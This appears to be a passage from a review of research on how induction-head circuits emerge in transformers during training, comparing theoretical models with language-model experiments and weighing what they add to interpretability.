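Nichani and colleagues train the first layer first, while the other accounts suggest that the previous-token head forms last. Most of this conflict comes from different starting points. In the Nichani proof, the first layer would learn nothing if β₀, the matching layer's initial strength, were zero, just as p gets no gradient in Reddy's model while m is zero. The proof therefore assumes a working readout and the beginnings of a matching layer, and explains what the previous-token head learns once these are in place. The other accounts show the readout and matching layer forming.

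Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, train all three parts together from zero, so the order in which they are learned is a result rather than an assumption. They again use the task of labelling an item from N item–label pairs, and they train a disentangled transformer. They prove that, because of symmetries in the data, only 19 independent quantities can change during training, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these, corresponding to r, m and p, formed the induction head. A model restricted to these three learned slightly faster than one with all 19.

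Muşat and colleagues prove that in the restricted model, the readout emerges first, then the matching layer, then the previous-token head. With N pairs in the prompt, the readout takes time proportional to N and the other two take time proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time the circuit takes to form.

The square comes from two successive dilutions. An untrained attention layer returns an average of the whole prompt, in which the correct label's share is only about 1/(2N), so the readout forms slowly. The matching layer depends on this diluted output and on a first layer that still averages over everything before each position, so that each label contains only a weak signal from its own item. Once the readout and the matching layer have formed, the previous-token head gets a strong gradient and forms quickly.

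The theorem requires the vectors for items, labels and positions to be exactly perpendicular, and the item to be labelled must always match the last pair. It counts a part as having emerged when its weight reaches only 1/2. For the previous-token head, the right position then gets only about 1.65 times as much attention as any other. The theorem gives the order in which the parts reach this threshold, but doesn't show that one finishes forming before the next begins.

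The order in which the layers learn is harder to see in ordinary networks. Edelman and colleagues found clear evidence that the second layer learns first in their simplified model, but less clear evidence in full transformers. In Reddy's full network, the two attention patterns appeared together. In language models, the previous-token head may even form first, as the transplant experiment by Şahin and colleagues suggests. This would not contradict the theories, because a previous-token head that forms for other reasons would give the matching layer a stronger signal.

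### Why is the change so sudden?

The Nichani proof doesn't address this question, because its two stages are part of the training procedure. Edelman and colleagues and Reddy both offer explanations, but they seem to disagree about the role of partial solutions. In Edelman's Markov chain task, a simpler strategy delays the circuit, but in Reddy's labelling task, the circuit rarely forms without one. This is probably because the two strategies train different weights. Picking a label from the prompt trains the readout, which the finished circuit also uses. Counting single tokens relies on a matching table with equal entries and on attention to the current token, and the network has to undo both.

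Reddy attributes the sharp drop to a chain of operations across several layers. But the one-layer network of Nguyen and Reddy also improves suddenly, without a previous-token head. Its progress depends on the product of two quantities, one that grows exponentially with the strength of matching and one that sets how much the attended label counts. Growth in either speeds up the other. A sudden change therefore does not require several layers, as long as the weights multiply one another in this way. The time until the change also depends exponentially on the initial weights, so similar networks can improve at very different times.

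On a related task, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Induction Heads* that accuracy rose more smoothly, and in less distinct stages, when a larger share of the training sequences was bursty.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, attribute the abrupt change to softmax. They study a single attention layer that learns to output the previous token, which is the previous-token head's job. Using methods from statistical physics, they calculate which attention pattern best balances fitting the data against keeping the weights small, for a given number of training sequences. With softmax, the two candidates are nearly uniform attention and copying the previous token. Copying improves as the number of sequences grows, and at about 300 in their main example it overtakes nearly uniform attention, so the best pattern changes abruptly. With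 linear attention, the layer first learns to attend evenly to the whole sequence, then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Trained networks closely followed both predictions.

This supports Reddy's view that the softmax creates steep drops in the loss, but it shows that one layer is enough. Calculations with linear attention, such as those of Edelman and colleagues, may therefore leave out part of what makes the change sudden.

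However, Lavie and colleagues found their jump by comparing networks trained on different numbers of sequences, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw a jump within single training runs. The amount of data grows with training time when every step uses new text, but a jump as data increases doesn't prove that there is a jump during training, or the reverse. The theorem of Muşat and colleagues doesn't show whether the change during training is sudden either, because a gradual change could also take a time proportional to N².

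Lavie and colleagues conclude that a discontinuous transition gives no warning. That may not hold for the whole circuit, because the network in Reddy's experiments got steadily better at choosing labels from the prompt before the jump. A task that consists only of copying the previous token has no such preliminary stage.

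## Do the theories hold in language models, and what do they add to interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a trained neural network's weights and activations to try to work out which algorithms it carries out. They discovered the induction head this way. But *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) points out that most of this research treats circuits as finished objects and doesn't trace them back to the training data. Nichani and colleagues also write in their introduction that earlier work had looked for the circuits in trained transformers, but nobody yet knew how training produces them.

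With a theory of training, researchers could explain why a circuit forms, predict when and from which data it will form, and know which weight patterns to look for. The theories in the previous two sections explain why the circuit forms, at least in small models: even a weak version of one part gives the next part a useful gradient. Their predictions are harder to check in language models, because researchers can't vary one statistic at a time in real text.

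### When does the circuit form?

The theories predict that the circuit takes longer to form when the prompt contains more irrelevant material. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) derives this from a toy model with one attention layer. The model receives T random vectors with d entries each, and only the last vector determines the answer. It has to learn where to attend and how to turn the right vector into the answer. The output weights learn first, as in Reddy's model, but slowly, because attention is spread evenly at first and the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of what they receive. The initial plateau lasts for a time proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

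Zucchet and colleagues then trained standard two-layer transformers on a recall task. Each prompt has N pairs of tokens followed by a single query, and the model must give the query's partner. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew in proportion to N^2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made learning take nearly five times as long. The 2025 theorem in the previous section gives N² for a much simpler model, so doubling the pairs would make learning take four times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the network has to learn two attention patterns together, but they didn't test this.

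The close match may be partly luck. On a version of the toy task, a full transformer's plateau grew as T^0.80 · d^1.29, whereas the theory gives exponents of about 1 and 0.5. The optimizer, the architecture and details of the task all changed the exponents. The theory correctly predicts that the plateau grows with T and d, but not how fast.

In language models, even the direction can look wrong. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 350 million parameters on web text and added six Pythia models with up to 7 billion. For each model, they located the point where the best prefix-matching score began to rise. The number of updates (gradient steps) before this point depended on the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence:

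updates ≈ 570,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the context cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by about 35%. But each update uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by about 30%. Doubling the batch cuts updates by about 23% and raises tokens by about 55%. These opposite effects on updates and tokens may explain much of the disagreement between earlier reports of when induction heads form.

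When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to four-fifths of the models, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the rest. Model size made no detectable difference, though the evidence for this is weaker above 350 million parameters because all the Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes.

Longer contexts thus reduce the number of updates needed in language models but lengthen training in the recall task. These results need not conflict. In the recall task, the loss counts one query per sequence, so extra pairs add only wrong answers to choose from. In language modelling, the loss counts every token, so a longer context gives each update more predictions to learn from, as well as more repeated word pairs.

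Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweigh the harder search until they level off. In some of their runs, the heads appeared later again at the largest context sizes, where the law may break down, but the researchers aren't sure the harder search is the cause. The language results therefore neither confirm nor refute the predicted slowdown. A direct test would lengthen the context while holding the number of predictions and the amount of repetition fixed.

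### Which data produce it?

Repetition matters in all the accounts. In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, showing the relevant vector B times in a sequence shortens the plateau by a factor of about B. Repeating one vector across many sequences also helps, even when the test contains no repetition. The output weights learn that vector's direction early, and attention then improves for every other vector. In the recall task, repetition within prompts sped up learning by a factor of up to four, and repetition across prompts by a factor of up to two. Too much repetition led the model to adopt a shortcut, such as choosing the most frequent value in the prompt, which failed on prompts without repetition.

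Aoyama and colleagues measured how much repetition language-like data must contain for induction heads to form. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two quantities in the second half of each sequence. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, induction heads formed only when the two were high enough in combination, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. The heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with the numbers swapped, although both datasets had the same number of repeated pairs.

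The mutual-information account gives a possible reason. In a simple example, a chain has S equally common symbols, and each symbol has its own most likely successor, chosen afresh for every sequence. The next token is that successor with probability r, and otherwise a random draw from all S symbols. The formula from the Nichani proof gives a training signal of (S − 1)r² for the previous token. Doubling r quadruples the signal, whereas doubling the frequency of repeats at best doubles the number of places where the circuit can help. The comparison is rough, because the proof assumes sequences so long that every symbol recurs many times, and the frequency of repeats is not a variable in it.

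The thresholds don't carry over directly to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their language models, about 46% of tokens in a 1,024-token context are repeats, and the reliability is about 14%. Induction heads form even though the boundary fitted to the generated data puts the minimum reliability at that frequency at about 21%. The averages may be misleading because the generated data spread repetition evenly over all tokens, whereas in real text a name or technical term probably repeats far more reliably than an ordinary word.

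Chen and colleagues instead started with heads in real language models and looked for the text that produced them. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight given to one training sample would affect a chosen measurement, here the behaviour of a single head. The samples that most influenced induction heads were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, code, database entries and strings of meaningless characters.

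Chen and colleagues then retrained Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters over the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. In-context learning, by the loss-based measure of the 2022 study, rose and fell with the heads. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a coincidence in timing. However, repetitive text could also improve that measure through other parts of the network, and Chen and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause is possible.

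The most influential samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from earlier or later periods worked just as well. The heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in the window, so no small set of special documents triggers the change. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads develop through steady accumulation, which influential samples only speed up. This fits the theories well. In the theories, gradients come from average statistics of the data, which a random 5% of samples still reflects, and a steady supply of data can produce a sudden change when the weights multiply one another.

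Chen and colleagues also applied this finding by having a language model describe the patterns in the samples that most influenced the 14-million-parameter model, and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction-head scores by 10% to 16% in all four model sizes. For the largest model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than its own.

Forming induction heads sooner isn't always better. Aoyama and colleagues fixed the context at 1,024 tokens and got the lowest final loss with a batch size of 64. Larger batches formed the heads in fewer updates but produced a worse model for the same amount of text.

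### Which parts and patterns should researchers look for?

Measurements on saved checkpoints show which parts of a circuit appear together, but not which parts delay the others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested for these delays by "clamping", which means fixing one part of the computation at its ideal behaviour from the start of training and letting the network learn the rest. Their two-layer attention-only model received two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a third.

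When Singh and colleagues clamped the first layer's attention to the previous token, little changed, and the loss still fell abruptly after a plateau. Clamping everything the first layer does shortened the drop from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When they clamped the whole matching operation and left only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly. It also fell more smoothly when they clamped the first layer and copying, leaving only the second layer's matching. They conclude that the phase change comes from three interacting parts: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the attended label to the output, which researchers had often assumed was easy.

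These parts roughly correspond to the three weights in Reddy's model, but the evidence comes from intervening on a real but tiny transformer. The division also explains differences in timing. More classes of character slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in language models, though they did not test this.

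Their results also suggest that looking for circuits by deleting heads could easily lead a researcher to dismiss a working induction head as irrelevant. Several second-layer heads learned the same job, so deleting any one of them had almost no effect, except for deleting the strongest, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Yet the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and each of the eight heads could learn the task when it was the only one available during training.

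Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, come closest to listing the patterns to look for. They consider a broad class of tasks in which the model must use short blocks of tokens from the prompt. If the data look the same after certain changes, such as swapping one pair of associated tokens for another, the average gradient must have the same symmetry. They prove that if a network's weights start as a combination of certain simple actions, they remain a combination of those actions throughout training. These actions include "attend to the previous position" and "match the current token with what an earlier head copied".

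A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 of these coordinates, and only four grew substantially in training. Three form the induction head, and the fourth stores fixed associations in the weights. When training could change only those four, the model learned in much the same way as when training could change everything.

With so few coordinates, Musat and colleagues can calculate how memorising competes with reading the prompt. Once the model has memorised that "Turing" usually follows "Alan", only rare names and exceptions such as "Alan Baker" still push it to use the prompt. If f is the share of rare tokens and v is the share of exceptions among the common ones, the gradient on the induction head shrinks to

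f + (1 − f)v

of its original size. With 10% rare tokens and 20% exceptions, it falls to 28%. A second theorem says that this gradient grows in proportion to burstiness, provided that irrelevant blocks greatly outnumber relevant ones. Unlike Reddy's three-weight model, this result follows from the equations of a simplified transformer.

In a three-layer model, any two layers can form an induction head, so three versions of the circuit are possible. Musat and colleagues varied two of the initial weights and recorded which version prevailed. The size of a circuit's own initial weights only partly explained whether it did. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed a large initial value for a weight that belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Their explanation is that this weight strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3.

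They also used the coordinates to detect circuits automatically. They trained deeper models on a task that requires two lookups in a row, expressed the trained weights in these coordinates, and removed every coordinate that didn't affect performance. The remaining coordinates gave a readable description of the circuit, including small "aiding" components that reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. Methods that only keep or delete whole heads would miss these components.

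### Does this help interpretability?

There is a good case for doubting that the theories add much to interpretability. Researchers found the induction head by inspecting trained models, years before anyone proved that training produces it. Even the Nichani proof depended on inspection, since its simplified model copies the weight pattern of a trained one. To use the coordinates of Musat and colleagues, researchers must know the task and its symmetries in advance, which they don't when they study a language model. Their theorem also assumes fixed value weights and perpendicular token vectors, and only experiments suggest that networks starting elsewhere move towards these coordinates.

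The results that work best in language models also depend little on the proofs. The law for when induction heads form is a regression, and the search for influential data would have worked just as well without any theory of how they form.

The theories have made a few predictions that inspection alone would not have produced. Edelman and colleagues derived a brief preference for odd distances and also found it in real transformers. Zucchet and colleagues worked out how both kinds of repetition should affect a toy model and then saw the same trends in full transformers, though others had already noticed that repetition helps. The aiding components are also a new finding, but it came from examining trained weights in better coordinates, not from a prediction.

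All these successes come from small models on artificial tasks. Musat and colleagues argue that theory could matter more in future, because unpredictable skills make language models harder to develop safely, and understanding better how circuits emerge could reduce that risk. The sceptic's objection would be much weaker if a theory of training had identified a circuit in a language model before anyone found it by inspection, but none of these studies has done that.
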